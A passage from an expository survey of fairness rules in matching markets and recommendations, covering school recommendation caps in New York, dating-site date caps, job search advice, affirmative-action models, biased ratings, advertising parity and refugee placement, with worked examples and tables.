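Chiang and colleagues tested the method in the autumn of 2025 with 15 programmes, none of them in the Bronx or Staten Island. They set the caps so that programmes would still admit at least 95% of High-chance applicants even if 40% of students followed the advice. They then randomly assigned each middle school to have all, half or none of its eligible students receive recommendations. The city emailed the parents of 444 students, and another 822 students formed the control group. The emails highlighted information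 that every family could already find elsewhere.

Chiang and colleagues also worked out which programmes the software would have recommended to each control student, to make the groups comparable. The p-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the emails had no effect.

| Outcome | Emailed | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed a recommended programme | 16.4% | 10.5% | 0.011 |
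| Got a place in a recommended programme | 5.6% | 3.3% | 0.071 |
| Listed any of the 15 programmes | 36.5% | 29.6% | 0.104 |
| Got a place in any of the 15 programmes | 8.3% | 6.3% | 0.344 |

The emails changed where students applied, but there is weaker evidence that they changed where students went. Twenty-five emailed students got a place in a recommended programme, about ten more than would have at the control group's rate. Adjusted for differences between the schools, the estimated gain was 2.7 percentage points with a standard error of 1.6, so the true effect could be zero or nearly 6 points. The average graduation rate, college readiness and safety of the schools that admitted the students did not change significantly.

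No recommended programme rejected an emailed student. The caps were meant to achieve this, but with only 444 students in the emailed group, crowding was unlikely even without them.

The effect on applications is also less certain than you would conclude from its p-value. In middle schools where half of the eligible students got emails, those who didn't get one listed recommended programmes about 8 percentage points more often than students in schools with no emails. In that analysis, receiving an email made a difference of only 2 points, which could easily be chance. Families may have passed the advice on, in which case the main comparison understates the effect of the advice. The schools may also have differed to begin with.

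The trial couldn't measure the gap between these middle schools and the rest of the city, because it included no students from other middle schools. About ten extra places would hardly have changed that gap. A place in a recommended programme also doesn't necessarily make a student better off. In a survey after the deadline, families who ignored a recommendation most often said that the programme's subject didn't suit their child.

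### Did other students lose places?

The trial did not track the students competing for the same places. More than half of the recommended programmes had been oversubscribed the year before, so a few students probably lost a place to someone who had received an email.

In simulations where 20% of students followed capped recommendations, the average acceptance rate at these programmes fell from 63.8% to 49.0% for applicants with a Medium chance, and from 8.4% to 5.6% for those with a Low chance. The caps protected only applicants whose chance was High. Such recommendations are therefore not a Pareto improvement, even when they place more students from the target middle schools.

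Only 13% of the students who lost places came from those middle schools, so the places moved in the intended direction. But most of the students who lost places were poor too. Of these students, 75.7% qualified for free or reduced-price meals, compared with 86.1% of those who gained places and a city average of 73%.

The number of places at good schools also limits what recommendations can do. Chiang and colleagues estimate that if every student followed the advice, the 15 programmes could take 873 of the 4,982 eligible students while still admitting 95% of High-chance applicants. In 2024–25 the programmes took 42. The caps also need regular updating, because four of the 15 fell to zero when Chiang and colleagues recalculated them with the next year's applications.

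### Dating recommendations and "effective dates"

On a dating site, the options are people, and a popular person can receive more interest than they have time for. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, studied CoupLink, a Japanese service where men usually send the first "like". If the woman likes the man back, the two can exchange messages, which the paper calls a date. The chance that recommending a woman to a man leads to a date is

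dating rate = P(he logs in) × P(he likes her) × P(she logs in) × P(she likes him back).

CoupLink's existing system came close to showing each man the women with the highest dating rates, so women who logged in often and returned most of the likes they received appeared on many men's lists.

To account for crowding, Sekiya and colleagues count effective dates. If a woman gets several dates on the same day, only one, picked at random, counts. A woman who can expect μ dates then contributes about 1 − *e*^−μ effective dates. If one woman can expect four dates and three others none, the total is 0.98 effective dates. If the site spreads its recommendations so that each woman can expect 0.6 dates, the total number of dates falls from 4 to 2.4, but effective dates rise to 1.80.

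Sekiya and colleagues use a version of deferred acceptance in which men and women rank each other by dating rate. Each man sees a fixed number of women, and each woman has a cap on the expected number of dates from her recommendations. With a cap of 1.5, a woman whose dating rate is 0.05 with every man can appear on 30 lists, while a woman whose rate is 0.005 can appear on 300. They prove that the same result comes from going through all pairs from the highest dating rate to the lowest and recommending each pair as far as both people still have room. This simple procedure makes the method fast enough for a large site.

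They simulated a market with about 8,000 men and 5,000 women, using CoupLink's own predictions.

| | Existing system | At most 140 men per woman | At most 1.5 expected dates per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates per man | 0.118 | 0.103 | 0.093 |
| Effective dates per man | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| Woman's chance of a date | 8.6% | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| Man's chance of a date | 4.9% | 4.2% | 4.0% |

Capping expected dates lowered total dates by more than a fifth but raised effective dates by 7%. More women but fewer men had at least one date. Efficiency therefore rose only if a date with a woman who already has several is worth much less than other dates.

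The gains in effective dates and in women's chances are also not separate evidence. Each woman contributes at most one effective date per day, so the number of effective dates is close to the number of women who have any date. A method that spreads dates across more women tends to improve both.

Across caps from 0.4 to 8 expected dates, looser caps produced more dates in total. But the number of effective dates peaked at a cap of 1.5, because tighter caps blocked promising pairs and looser ones let crowding return. That cap was about ten times the average woman's expected number of dates, so it affected only a few very popular women.

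In January 2026, CoupLink used this cap for two weeks in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, while Kansai and Tokai kept the existing system. Compared with those regions, women in Kanto received more likes. There was no clear change in the number of dates or effective dates, or in people's chances of having a date. Messaging stayed flat or fell slightly.

Sekiya and colleagues then excluded the 0.1% of daily records belonging to the most popular women. Among everyone else, effective dates and the chance of a date rose, while messaging did not change. This can't show that the whole market did better, because it leaves out the women who lost attention. Before the change, these women received 4.6% of Kanto's recommendations. Their lost dates may have mattered little, because their dates had led to an exchange of messages only about a third as often as other women's did. The experiment compared only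 two areas, so Sekiya and colleagues treat its measures of statistical significance as suggestive.

### When most job seekers get advice

A much larger trial in Denmark tested what happens when most people in a market get advice without any caps. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, working paper 2023, final version 2026) studied about 92,000 people receiving unemployment benefits. The public employment service's website showed some of them how many vacancies there were in the occupations they had chosen, suggested related occupations to others, and did both for a third group. The control group saw only general information about the site. The share of job seekers who received advice varied at random between regions.

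In regions where fewer than half of job seekers received advice, it raised their working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. In regions where more than three-quarters received it, advised job seekers did about as well as the control group and significantly worse than those advised in the first regions. The researchers' IZA World of Labor article, *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, gives a smaller figure for the first gain, "more than 5%", but also reports that the gain disappeared when most people were advised.

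Altmann and colleagues found no evidence that the advice harmed job seekers who did not receive it. If anything, the control group did better when more of the others were advised. The advice harmed other advised job seekers, because people with similar profiles received similar suggestions and competed for the same jobs. The website drew its suggestions from the five most common moves that earlier job seekers had made out of each occupation, so it directed everyone from one occupation towards the same few alternatives.

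Advice raised job seekers' earnings when only a minority received it, which opened a gap between them and everyone else. Both the gain and the gap disappeared when nearly everyone was advised. Caps like New York's are meant to prevent the loss of that gain, but the New York trial was too small to test whether they would. Altmann and colleagues suggest limiting the scale of the advice and matching it to the people it helps most. Suggestions of new occupations mainly helped people whose own occupations had poor prospects, while vacancy counts did more for people whose occupations had many openings per job seeker.

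### Capping an option or penalising a group

Recommending a popular school to fewer people is different from penalising the students who tend to get into it. Suppose the city in the ten-student example recommends every school within reach and makes Elm rank students from the centre last, instead of capping recommendations for Elm. Elm then admits all four students from the edge and rejects both of its applicants from the centre. Eight of the ten students still get a place, but the gap in placement rates goes from 22 points in favour of the centre to 33 points in favour of the edge.

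The cap places all ten students because it directs two centre students to empty places before they apply. The penalty would have worked equally well if the students Elm rejected had also listed Fir and Oak, because they could have taken the empty places there.

New York's scheme favoured students from certain middle schools, because only they received recommendations. But it gave them only information, with no priority in admissions. Any student could still apply to a programme that the city had not recommended to them, and the programme would rank them as before.

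The distinction is less clear in dating, where capping an option takes attention away from a person. CoupLink's cap depends on each woman's own expected dates. By contrast, a penalty-only rule for groups, like the one in the ridesharing example, would also make the least popular members of a well-served group less visible, even though there is no crowding around them. A cap could still have unequal effects if most of the very popular women belonged to the same group.

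## Hiring and rating platforms: when the rules change how people behave

Most of the models so far treat merit as fixed. But workers are more likely to train if training will get them a better job, and people who sell services online work harder if a good rating brings in more customers. A fairness rule that changes these rewards can therefore raise or lower merit.

### How a low expectation confirms itself

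In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) model employers who promote workers to a skilled job. Workers decide whether to train before they meet an employer. The employer sees a worker's test result and group, but not whether the worker has trained. Both groups have the same training costs.

This example uses one of their tests with different numbers. Workers' training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the skilled job is worth 90 to each of them. A trained worker passes the test half the time and otherwise gets an unclear result. An untrained worker fails 80% of the time and otherwise gets an unclear result. An employer makes a profit of 2 on each trained worker it promotes and loses 5 on each untrained one, measured on a separate scale.

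Employers promote everyone who passes and nobody who fails, so they only have to decide what to do about unclear results:

- **Lenient employers promote workers with unclear results.** Trained workers always get the job and untrained workers get it 20% of the time. Training raises the chance by 80 percentage points, which is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, so 72% of the group trains.
- **Strict employers reject workers with unclear results.** Trained workers get the job half of the time and untrained workers never do. Training is worth 0.5 × 90 = 45, so 45% of the group trains.

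Each policy is the most profitable one given how the group responds to it. If 72 out of 100 workers have trained, 36 trained workers and 5.6 untrained ones get unclear results, and promoting them all earns 36 × 2 − 5.6 × 5 = 44. If only 45 have trained, 22.5 trained workers and 11 untrained ones get unclear results, and promoting them all loses 10. Promoting workers with unclear results breaks even when 50% of the group has trained.

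Employers can therefore be lenient with group A and strict with group B, and experience will confirm their expectations of both groups. They expect few members of B to have trained, so they reject those with unclear results. Training is then less worthwhile for members of B, so fewer of them train.

| | Group A (lenient) | Group B (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who train | 72% | 45% |
| Workers who get the skilled job | 77.6% | 22.5% |
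| Employers' profit per 100 workers | 116 | 45 |

If employers became lenient with B and its members responded, the 55-point gap in promotion rates would disappear and the profit from B would rise from 45 to 116. Every member of B would also expect to gain at least 18, because even someone who never trains would have a 20% chance of a job worth 90. Nobody in A would lose, and the change would be both a joint improvement and, in expectation, a Pareto improvement. Coate and Loury prove more generally that when several expectations can be self-fulfilling, the most optimistic one is best for both workers and employers.

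This result depends on employers being able to promote as many workers as they like. If the number of skilled jobs were fixed, some of B's gains would come from A.

No single employer can bring about the change, because workers don't know which employer they will meet. One lenient firm hardly affects their decision to train, and it loses money on the workers it promotes.

A rule that made employers strict with A as well would also close the gap, but by bringing A down to B's level. Only 45% of A would then train, and the profit per 100 members of A would fall from 116 to 45.

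### How a quota can make the gap last

Coate and Loury consider a quota that requires employers to promote the same share of each group. A rule that employers treat equal test results equally would be simpler, but it would be hard to enforce because regulators can rarely see everything an employer knew about a candidate.

Suppose group B makes up 5% of workers. Employers could meet the quota by promoting fewer members of A, but because B is so small, they lose less by promoting more of its members. Promoting everyone in B who passes or gets an unclear result raises B's promotion rate to only 56%. To reach 77.6%, employers must also promote about half of B's members who fail.

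An untrained member of B now has a 59% chance of the job. Training raises that to 100%, a gain worth only 37, so the share of B that trains falls from 45% to 37%. Employers then have to promote more workers who fail, which further weakens the incentive to train. The share that trains drops to 32% in the next round and eventually settles at 28%.

Both groups now have the same promotion rate, and many more members of B have good jobs. But 72% of A have trained, compared with 28% of B, and employers lose 192 on every 100 members of B. If the government abolishes the quota, employers become strict again and the original gap in promotion rates returns. Coate and Loury call this outcome patronising, because employers meet the quota by expecting less of B, and members of B then train at the low rate employers expected.

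The same quota works if the groups are equally large. Employers then meet it by promoting everyone in B with an unclear result and turning away some members of A with unclear results. They don't promote anyone who fails, so 72% of B trains. After a few rounds of adjustment, 72% of each group trains and the government can remove the quota without reopening the gap. With these numbers, the quota backfires only if B makes up less than about 17% of workers.

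A weaker quota would work even if B made up only 5% of workers. Suppose employers must promote at least 60% of B. At first, they promote everyone in B with an unclear result and about 9% of those who fail, and 65% of B trains. Promoting workers with unclear results is then profitable, so employers choose to promote 72% of B. They no longer have to promote anyone who fails, and the share of B that trains rises to 72%. Full parity doesn't work because it forces employers to promote many untrained workers before B can respond.

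### What decides between the two outcomes

Training is pointless if employers promote everybody or nobody, and most valuable somewhere in between. Lowering a very demanding standard therefore encourages training, but lowering an already lenient one discourages it.

A higher standard makes promotion harder, but it may also lead more people to train. Coate and Loury prove that if the first effect is always larger, a quota must lead employers to expect the same of both groups. If the second effect can be larger, a low standard and a higher one can produce the same promotion rate, so either can satisfy the quota. As a rough guide, they suggest that a quota will remove the stereotype if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentive is strongest. Neither is true in the example, where failing proves that a worker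 hasn't trained and the best return of 72 exceeds the average cost of 50. These conditions guarantee success, but a quota can also succeed without them, as it does when the groups are equally large.

Even a quota that removes the stereotype may not raise efficiency, because employers could come to expect less of group A instead of more of group B. That would leave both groups worse off.

A quota can also backfire if the groups start with different training costs, for example because B's schools are worse. Coate and Loury show that if employers' standards are already lenient for both groups, a modest quota can narrow the gap in promotions while widening the gap in training.

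In the model, a penalty on A alone can also sometimes help. If the standard for A is so lenient that raising it would lead more people to train, a rule that raises it slightly would increase employers' profits. Employers have already chosen the most profitable standard for the current level of training, so a small change costs them very little, and they gain more than that from the extra training. If fewer members of A are then promoted, the gap in promotion rates also narrows. But some members of A would be worse off, and the gap in training would widen.

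### Subsidies and fines

Coate and Loury generally favor paying workers in the disadvantaged group who win promotion, because the payment makes training more valuable whatever standard employers use. In the example, a payment of 12 makes the job worth 102 to members of B. Even under strict employers, 51% of B's members then train, just above the break-even point, so employers become lenient and the share rises to 82%. When the payments stop, it settles at 72%, the same as for A. The payments would not work if employers promoted nobody from B, because no one would expect to collect them. In that case, Coate and Loury think a quota may be the only way to make progress.

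Paying employers for each member of B they promote is riskier. With the same numbers, any payment between about 0.3 and 5 makes it profitable to promote workers with unclear results, and 72% of B's members train. A payment above 5 makes it profitable to promote everyone, so nobody in B trains.

*Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018) describes an experiment that created this kind of discrimination in a laboratory market, with participants acting as firms and workers. Firms were then paid to hire workers from the group that was losing out. The payments practically eliminated the discrimination, and their size and duration made little difference. The experiment doesn't establish that the gains would last after the payments stopped, although they do in the worked example.

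Loury later argued for "developmental affirmative action", which focuses on building competitive skills. He expected it to avoid many of the problems that preferences can cause for incentives and for the reputations of the people they help.

Fining employers for unequal hiring rates can also fail or backfire. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (Montaseri and Gohari, 2024) compares different formulas for the fine. If the fine is proportional to the gap in hiring rates, a high enough rate leads an employer to close the gap. If it is proportional to the square of the gap, the fine almost vanishes when the gap is small, so no finite rate can guarantee equal hiring. When hiring decisions also affect people's later qualifications, Montaseri and Gohari find cases where a fine prevents two groups from becoming equally qualified, although they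 would have done so without it.

### A temporary rule at the point of entry

Hu and Chen (2017), in *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market*, propose a hiring rule that applies only to entry-level jobs. They develop it further in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2017). Their model has two stages:

1. **The temporary market.** Firms see how much each applicant has invested in training and must hire the same proportion of each group.
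2. **The permanent market.** Firms hire people with good enough track records, whatever their group.

Both groups have the same distribution of ability, but a group's reputation (the share of its members who have recently done well at work) affects how much its members must spend to train. Hu and Chen base this assumption on research into how a group's social standing affects its members' access to resources. If firms require the same training from everyone, fewer members of the group with the worse reputation can afford it, so fewer build good track records and the group's reputation stays low.

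Suppose two equally large groups have abilities spread evenly from 0 to 100. Because training costs B more, a single training requirement admits members of A with abilities above 50 and members of B with abilities above 80. Equal hiring rates would admit everyone above 65. A permanent job requires an ability of at least 70. Ignoring other effects of training, the results are:

| Entry rule | A in entry-level jobs | B in entry-level jobs | A in permanent jobs | B in permanent jobs |
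|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same training requirement | 50% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Same hiring rate | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |

The rule fills more permanent jobs and closes the gap. The members of A who no longer get entry-level jobs have abilities between 50 and 65, so they would not have kept their place in the permanent market anyway. As more members of B succeed, the group's reputation improves and training becomes cheaper for the next generation. Eventually firms would hire both groups at the same rate without the rule.

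Hu and Chen prove that the outcome in the permanent market is a Pareto improvement if firms want more skilled workers than they can find. Otherwise, more good workers would lower the extra pay for skilled work, which could hurt people who already had skilled jobs. The result also requires the permanent market to be more selective than the entry rule. If an ability of 60 were enough for a permanent job, the share of A in permanent jobs would fall from 40% to 35% while B's rose from 20% to 35%. This would still be a joint improvement, but some members of A would be worse off. The comparison also leaves out the entry-level jobs that members of A lose.

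Hu and Chen's rule avoids the patronising outcome partly because firms can see how much each applicant has invested. A firm may require less training from B than from A at first, but anyone who doesn't meet the requirement isn't hired, and those who are hired still have to perform well to win a permanent job. In Coate and Loury's model, promotion is the final reward, and under a quota, people who invested nothing can still get it.

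Both models are theoretical. To test whether a temporary rule has permanent effects, researchers would need to keep tracking whom employers hire and how many people in each group train after the rule ends.

### A platform with biased ratings

Customers' ratings can have a similar effect on effort. Smit and Santos (2026), in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, simulate a platform with 40 service providers, half from a dominant group and half from a marginalised one. Each provider chooses high or low effort and copies others in the same group who earn more. A job brings in 1.2 and high effort costs 1, so a provider keeps 0.2 per job with high effort and 1.2 with low effort. High effort therefore pays only if it attracts at least six times as many jobs.

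Each provider has a Good or Bad rating from their latest job. Low effort always earns a Bad rating. High effort always earns dominant providers a Good rating, but users sometimes wrongly give marginalised providers a Bad rating for it, and the rating bias is how often this happens.

A user chooses from a list of providers, giving less weight to those with Bad ratings. In one set of tests, a Bad rating carried a fifth of the weight of a Good one. If the platform showed all providers equally often, high effort would bring a dominant provider about five times as many jobs as low effort would. With a rating bias of 15%, it would bring a marginalised provider only about 4.4 times as many. Neither increase is enough to make high effort worthwhile, so the platform must also show providers with Good ratings more often.

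The designer chooses how many places on the list go to providers with Good ratings, and how many of those places to reserve for marginalised providers. Efficiency here means user experience, which Smit and Santos measure by the average share of providers who make a high effort. They measure equity by comparing the two groups' average earnings after subtracting the cost of effort. They divide the worse-off group's figure by the better-off group's, so 1 means equality.

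| Change to the list | User experience | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| More places for Good ratings, up to the number that is best for equity | Improves | Improves |
| More places for Good ratings, beyond that number | Improves | Worsens |
| Some of those places reserved for marginalised providers | Barely changes | Improves a lot |
| Too many reserved places when the bias is low | Worsens | Worsens |

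The first two rows apply once the platform rewards Good ratings enough for both groups to work hard most of the time. Below that level, the effect on equity can differ. If ratings play no role, nobody makes an effort and the groups earn the same. With lists of ten, a rating bias of 30% and users who cared less about ratings, giving five places to Good ratings led only the dominant group to work hard, while giving them all ten led both groups to work hard.

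Adding places for providers with Good ratings beyond the number that is best for equity hardly increases effort. It mainly reduces how often users see marginalised providers, because some of them have undeserved Bad ratings. A designer who can't take providers' group into account then has to choose between user experience and equity.

Reserved places largely remove this conflict, because they change which hard-working providers users see without changing how many there are. When lists had 20 places and users cared a lot about ratings, equity was highest with three reserved places at a bias of 15% and nine at a bias of 50%. User experience suffered only when the bias was low and the number of reserved places was very high. In that case, dominant providers appeared almost as often with a Bad rating as with a Good one, so they had little reason to work hard.

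Smit and Santos tested reserved places in four populations of users, combining low or high rating bias with low or high sensitivity to ratings. They do not report the share of cases in which user experience and equity both improve, but at least two of the four populations allow a joint improvement over having no reserved places. In the two with high sensitivity, both measures peaked at the same number of reserved places, although the gain in user experience was very small. In the other two, the measures peaked at different numbers, but a smaller number of reserved places could still improve both.

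None of these choices acts only on the dominant group. The first favours anyone with a Good rating, and the second reserves places for marginalised providers. Reserving places leaves fewer for dominant providers, but a penalty that hid some dominant providers could have a different effect, because the platform would have to fill the empty places with Bad-rated providers if too few marginalised providers had Good ratings.

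A real platform would have to estimate the rating bias, and equity drops quickly if the number of reserved places is wrong. Smit and Santos tested this by setting the true bias at 35% and giving the designer only a range. Even when that range was 0 to 70%, choosing the number of reserved places cautiously gave better equity than reserving none, both on average and in the worst case.

The simulation also assumes that users can't see a provider's group when choosing, and that providers never leave the platform. Ratings on some real platforms are quite different from those in the model. Zhang, Cao and colleagues found in *Evolution of Discrimination on Online Platforms* that over 98% of the ratings for both African-American and white teachers on an online teaching platform were five stars. Similar ratings don't rule out bias, since one group may have to teach better to earn them. But when nearly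 everyone has the top rating, giving more places to highly rated teachers will do little to reward effort.

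## Advertising and refugee placement: cases where fairness costs efficiency

In the models of hiring and ratings, fairness rules changed how hard people worked. In an advertising market, they can also change who takes part, because advertisers who find the rules too costly can choose not to buy ads.

### When advertisers leave

An advertiser can reach two groups unequally without meaning to. *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier, 2022) cites Lambrecht and Tucker's study of advertisements for science and technology careers. Young women are in high demand as an audience and cost more to reach, so software that looks for the cheapest views shows them fewer of these advertisements.

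One remedy is a parity rule that requires each job advertiser to buy equal exposure to groups A and B. Peysakhovich and colleagues study this rule in a Fisher market, a model in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for scarce items and prices settle where supply equals demand. The platform enforces the rule by taxing an advertiser's purchases from the group it reaches more and paying an equal subsidy on its purchases from the other. The platform can find the right tax without knowing what the advertisers value, by adjusting it after each round in proportion to the remaining imbalance. The taxes provably converge to the right level if the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate.

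In one example, four advertisers each have a budget of 1 and can keep what they don't spend. There is one advertising slot for each group, and advertisers can buy part of a slot. Only the two job advertisers have to follow the rule.

| | Value of A's slot | Value of B's slot | Buys without the rule | Buys with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertiser 1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | A third of A | Nothing |
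| Job advertiser 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | A third of B | Nothing |
| Other advertiser 1 | 5 | 2 | Two-thirds of A | All of A |
| Other advertiser 2 | 2 | 5 | Two-thirds of B | All of B |
| Price of each slot | | | 1.5 | 1 |

Under the rule, a job advertiser has to buy the two slots in equal amounts. The pair is worth 1.9 to each job advertiser but costs 2 even after prices fall to 1, so both leave. Exposure to job advertisements then falls from a third of a slot to nothing for both groups, including the one the rule was meant to protect. The two job advertisers together had already reached both groups equally, so the rule wasn't needed to balance total exposure.

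By some measures, this outcome improves both fairness and efficiency. The gap in each job advertiser's exposure disappears, and the total value that advertisers get from the slots rises from 7.67 to 10 because the other advertisers value them more. The platform's revenue falls from 3 to 2. The people who would have seen the job advertisements also lose, but neither the exposure gap nor the advertisers' total value includes their loss.

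Peysakhovich and colleagues then simulated small random markets with eight buyers and ten items. The protected group's exposure did not fall in any of them, because nearly all buyers spent their whole budgets. In the earlier example, by contrast, the job advertisers were only just willing to pay the original price. The parity rules still made some buyers in the simulations worse off, and the resulting allocations could have been changed to help some people without hurting anyone.

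A platform can prevent the loss of job advertisements by setting a minimum for total exposure. It subsidises job advertisers' purchases of slots shown to the protected group until together they buy that minimum. Peysakhovich and colleagues prove that no other allocation could then help an advertiser, the platform or the protected group without hurting one of the others. Some subsidised advertisers can still lose, because rivals who are priced out of the protected group's slots compete harder for the rest.

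### A rule that can stop a market from forming

A small market may not survive a parity rule at all. Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani (2025), in *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market*, model sellers who collect data about several groups of people. A marketplace uses the data to train prediction software, sells the predictions and shares the revenue among the sellers. With *n* samples from a group, accuracy for that group is

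accuracy = *Z* − α × *n*^(−β), or zero if this is negative,

so each extra sample adds less than the one before. The fairness rule is that the marketplace accepts a dataset only if each group makes up a fixed share of it.

Suppose one seller records speech in three languages, and set *Z*, α and β to 1. If perfect accuracy in a language would earn the seller *v* and each sample costs *c*, the profit from collecting *n* samples is *v*(1 − 1/*n*) − *cn*. This is highest at *n* = √(*v*/*c*), where it equals *v* − 2√(*vc*), so a language is profitable only if *v* is more than four times *c*. Let *v* be 25 for the first language and 9 for the other two, and let *c* be 1 for the first two languages and 10 for the third. The seller collects five samples in the first language, three in the second and none in the third, which gives accuracies of 80%, 67% and zero and a total profit of 18.

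Now the marketplace requires equal amounts of all three. The best possible profit is 43 − 2√(43 × 12), which is about −2.4, so the seller produces nothing. Speakers of the second language lose the software they had, and speakers of the third gain nothing.

The result changes as more buyers arrive and every *v* rises in proportion.

| Number of buyers | Profit without the rule | Profit with the rule | Loss | Share lost |
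|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 0 | 18 | 100% |
| 10 times as many | 319 | 286 | 33 | 10.4% |
| 100 times as many | 3,950 | 3,846 | 105 | 2.6% |

The loss keeps growing, but it becomes a smaller share of profit. With ten times as many buyers, the rule also equalizes accuracy across the three languages, as intended. Accuracy rises from 67% to 83% in the third language and falls from 94% and 89% to 83% in the first two.

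Chaintreau and colleagues prove that the relative cost to sellers and to the marketplace shrinks towards zero as the potential value of at least one group's predictions grows without limit. In the limit, buyers do at least as well as they would without the rule. They also prove that if sellers would already have collected data on every group, requiring equal shares never stops a market from forming, but requiring any other fixed shares can. These results come from a simplified model in which data about one group never improves predictions for another. The rule is also stricter than necessary because it applies to each seller's dataset, which prevents a firm from specialising in one language.

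### Levelling down

Levelling down means narrowing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone in the other group. It can even hurt members of the group a rule is meant to help.

In another example from Peysakhovich and colleagues, four job applicants each have a budget of 1 to bid for the attention of two recruiters. All four prefer the first recruiter, but the two applicants in group A together get only a sixth of that recruiter's attention. A fairness rule then gives each group half. One applicant in group A gets more of the first recruiter's attention but is no better off because of the price. The other had relied entirely on the second recruiter, and applicants in group B now bid more for that recruiter. No applicant gains from the rule. Average benefit falls from 1.06 to 1.00 in group A and from 1.50 to 1.33 in group B, which narrows the gap between the groups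 by about a quarter.

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies cases where constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

Penalizing a well-off group levels down unless somebody else benefits from what the group gives up. Group B benefited when the college filled every seat, but nobody benefits when a dispatcher leaves a vehicle empty. The equity gap alone can't distinguish these two cases, but efficiency can if it counts the same people, because total benefit must fall when some people lose and nobody gains. The advertising example passed both tests only because efficiency counted advertisers, while the rule was meant to help their audience.

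### Refugee families with similar prospects

Resettlement agencies can use software to send families where they are most likely to find work. If the software already maximises expected employment, no fairness rule can raise it, so researchers measure how much a rule lowers it.

En, Faenza and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Online Resource Allocation*, use a rule about individual families instead of groups. For any two families who arrive in the same batch,

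γ × (difference in their expected chances of work) ≤ distance between the families.

The software assigns families by lottery, and the rule applies to their chances before the draw. Two families' chances of being placed at any one site can differ by no more than the distance between them. A higher γ makes the rule stricter.

Suppose half of all families have a 70% chance of finding work in one city and 30% in another, while the rest have chances of 68% and 32%. Each city can house half of the families. Software that maximises employment sends the first group to the first city and the second group to the second. Their chances of finding work are then 70% and 32%, although the families are almost alike, and the average is 51%. If a lottery instead gives every family an equal chance of going to either city, each family's overall chance of finding work is 50%. The lottery removes the 38-point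 gap and lowers average employment by 1 point, though half of the families still end up in the city with worse job prospects.

En and colleagues tested the rule with survey data on 3,674 refugee families at six sites in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia. A model estimated each family's chance of having an employed member at each site. The table shows the expected number of families with an employed member, first when the planner knows all arrivals in advance and then when families arrive in 50 batches.

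| γ | Arrivals known | Loss | Batch by batch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2,679 | | 2,584 | |
| 0.5 | 2,673 | 0.2% | 2,396 | 7.3% |
| 1 | 2,647 | 1.2% | 2,376 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 2,450 | 8.5% | 2,234 | 13.6% |
| 4 | 1,974 | 26.3% | 1,946 | 24.7% |

A mild fairness rule barely reduces employment if the planner knows in advance which families will arrive. Agencies don't know this, and without that knowledge even the mildest rule reduced employment by 7%. Part of this loss may come from the algorithm, which leaves families without a place if the lottery's assignments exceed the remaining capacity. En and colleagues note that an agency could handle such cases more leniently.

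The efficiency loss rises steeply above γ = 1 because the rule then restricts differences that no placement can remove. Suppose one family has a 90% chance of work at every site and another has 50%, so the distance between them is 40 points. At γ = 2, their expected chances may differ by only 20 points. No placement can raise the second family's chance above 50%, so the planner has to level down, reducing the first family's chance to 70% by sometimes leaving it without a placement.

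En and colleagues prove that the best fair allocation always keeps a minimum fraction of the highest possible total, and that this minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/γ. Their proof also levels down. It constructs an allocation that satisfies the rule at γ = 0.5, and for stricter rules it divides everybody's chance of a placement by 2γ, which shrinks all the differences. At γ = 4 that would mean an eighth as many placements, so the actual loss of 26% is much smaller than the proof allows.

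Without the rule, about a quarter of the pairs in the same batch were further apart than γ = 1 allows, and many families had almost no chance of work. With the rule, the average and median chances were similar and the worst outcomes disappeared. As in the homelessness study, though, these figures use the same estimates to assign places and to judge the results. The surveys recorded how a family did only at the site where it lived.

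### Which kinds of fairness cost nothing

How much efficiency is lost also depends on what a fairness rule equalises. In *The Price of Fairness in Bipartite Matching*, Castera, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2024) study a simpler problem in which each person can do some jobs and not others, and efficiency is the number of jobs filled. The table shows the share of jobs lost in the worst case, calculated from their results, where *K* is the number of groups.

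| Fairness rule | What each group gets | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | The worst-off group gets as many jobs as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on | 0 |
| Shapley | Its average number of jobs over all the orders in which the groups could choose | 0 |
| Opportunity fairness, with lotteries | The same fraction of the jobs it could fill if the other groups were absent | 1 − 1/(*K* − 1) |
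| Opportunity fairness, without lotteries | The same | 100% |

With two groups, opportunity fairness doesn't reduce the number of jobs filled, as long as lotteries are allowed. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be the number of jobs each group could fill alone, and let *M* be the number they could fill together. The planner can give the groups any numbers of jobs within these three limits. Dividing all *M* jobs in proportion to *M*₁ and *M*₂ gives the first group *M* × *M*₁ ÷ (*M*₁ + *M*₂). This is never more than *M*₁, because *M* can't exceed *M*₁ + *M*₂. The same is true for the second group, so the planner can divide the jobs this way and still fill all *M* of them.

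With three groups, up to half of the jobs can go unfilled. Suppose only group 1 can do 100 of the 102 jobs, and groups 2 and 3 compete for the other two. Either group could fill both jobs alone, so when they get one each, each gets 50% of what it could fill. If all groups must get the same percentage, group 1 can fill only 50 of its 100 jobs, and the total falls from 102 to 52. Leximin also gives groups 2 and 3 one job each, but it gives group 1 all 100, because it allows a group to do better when this takes nothing from the others.

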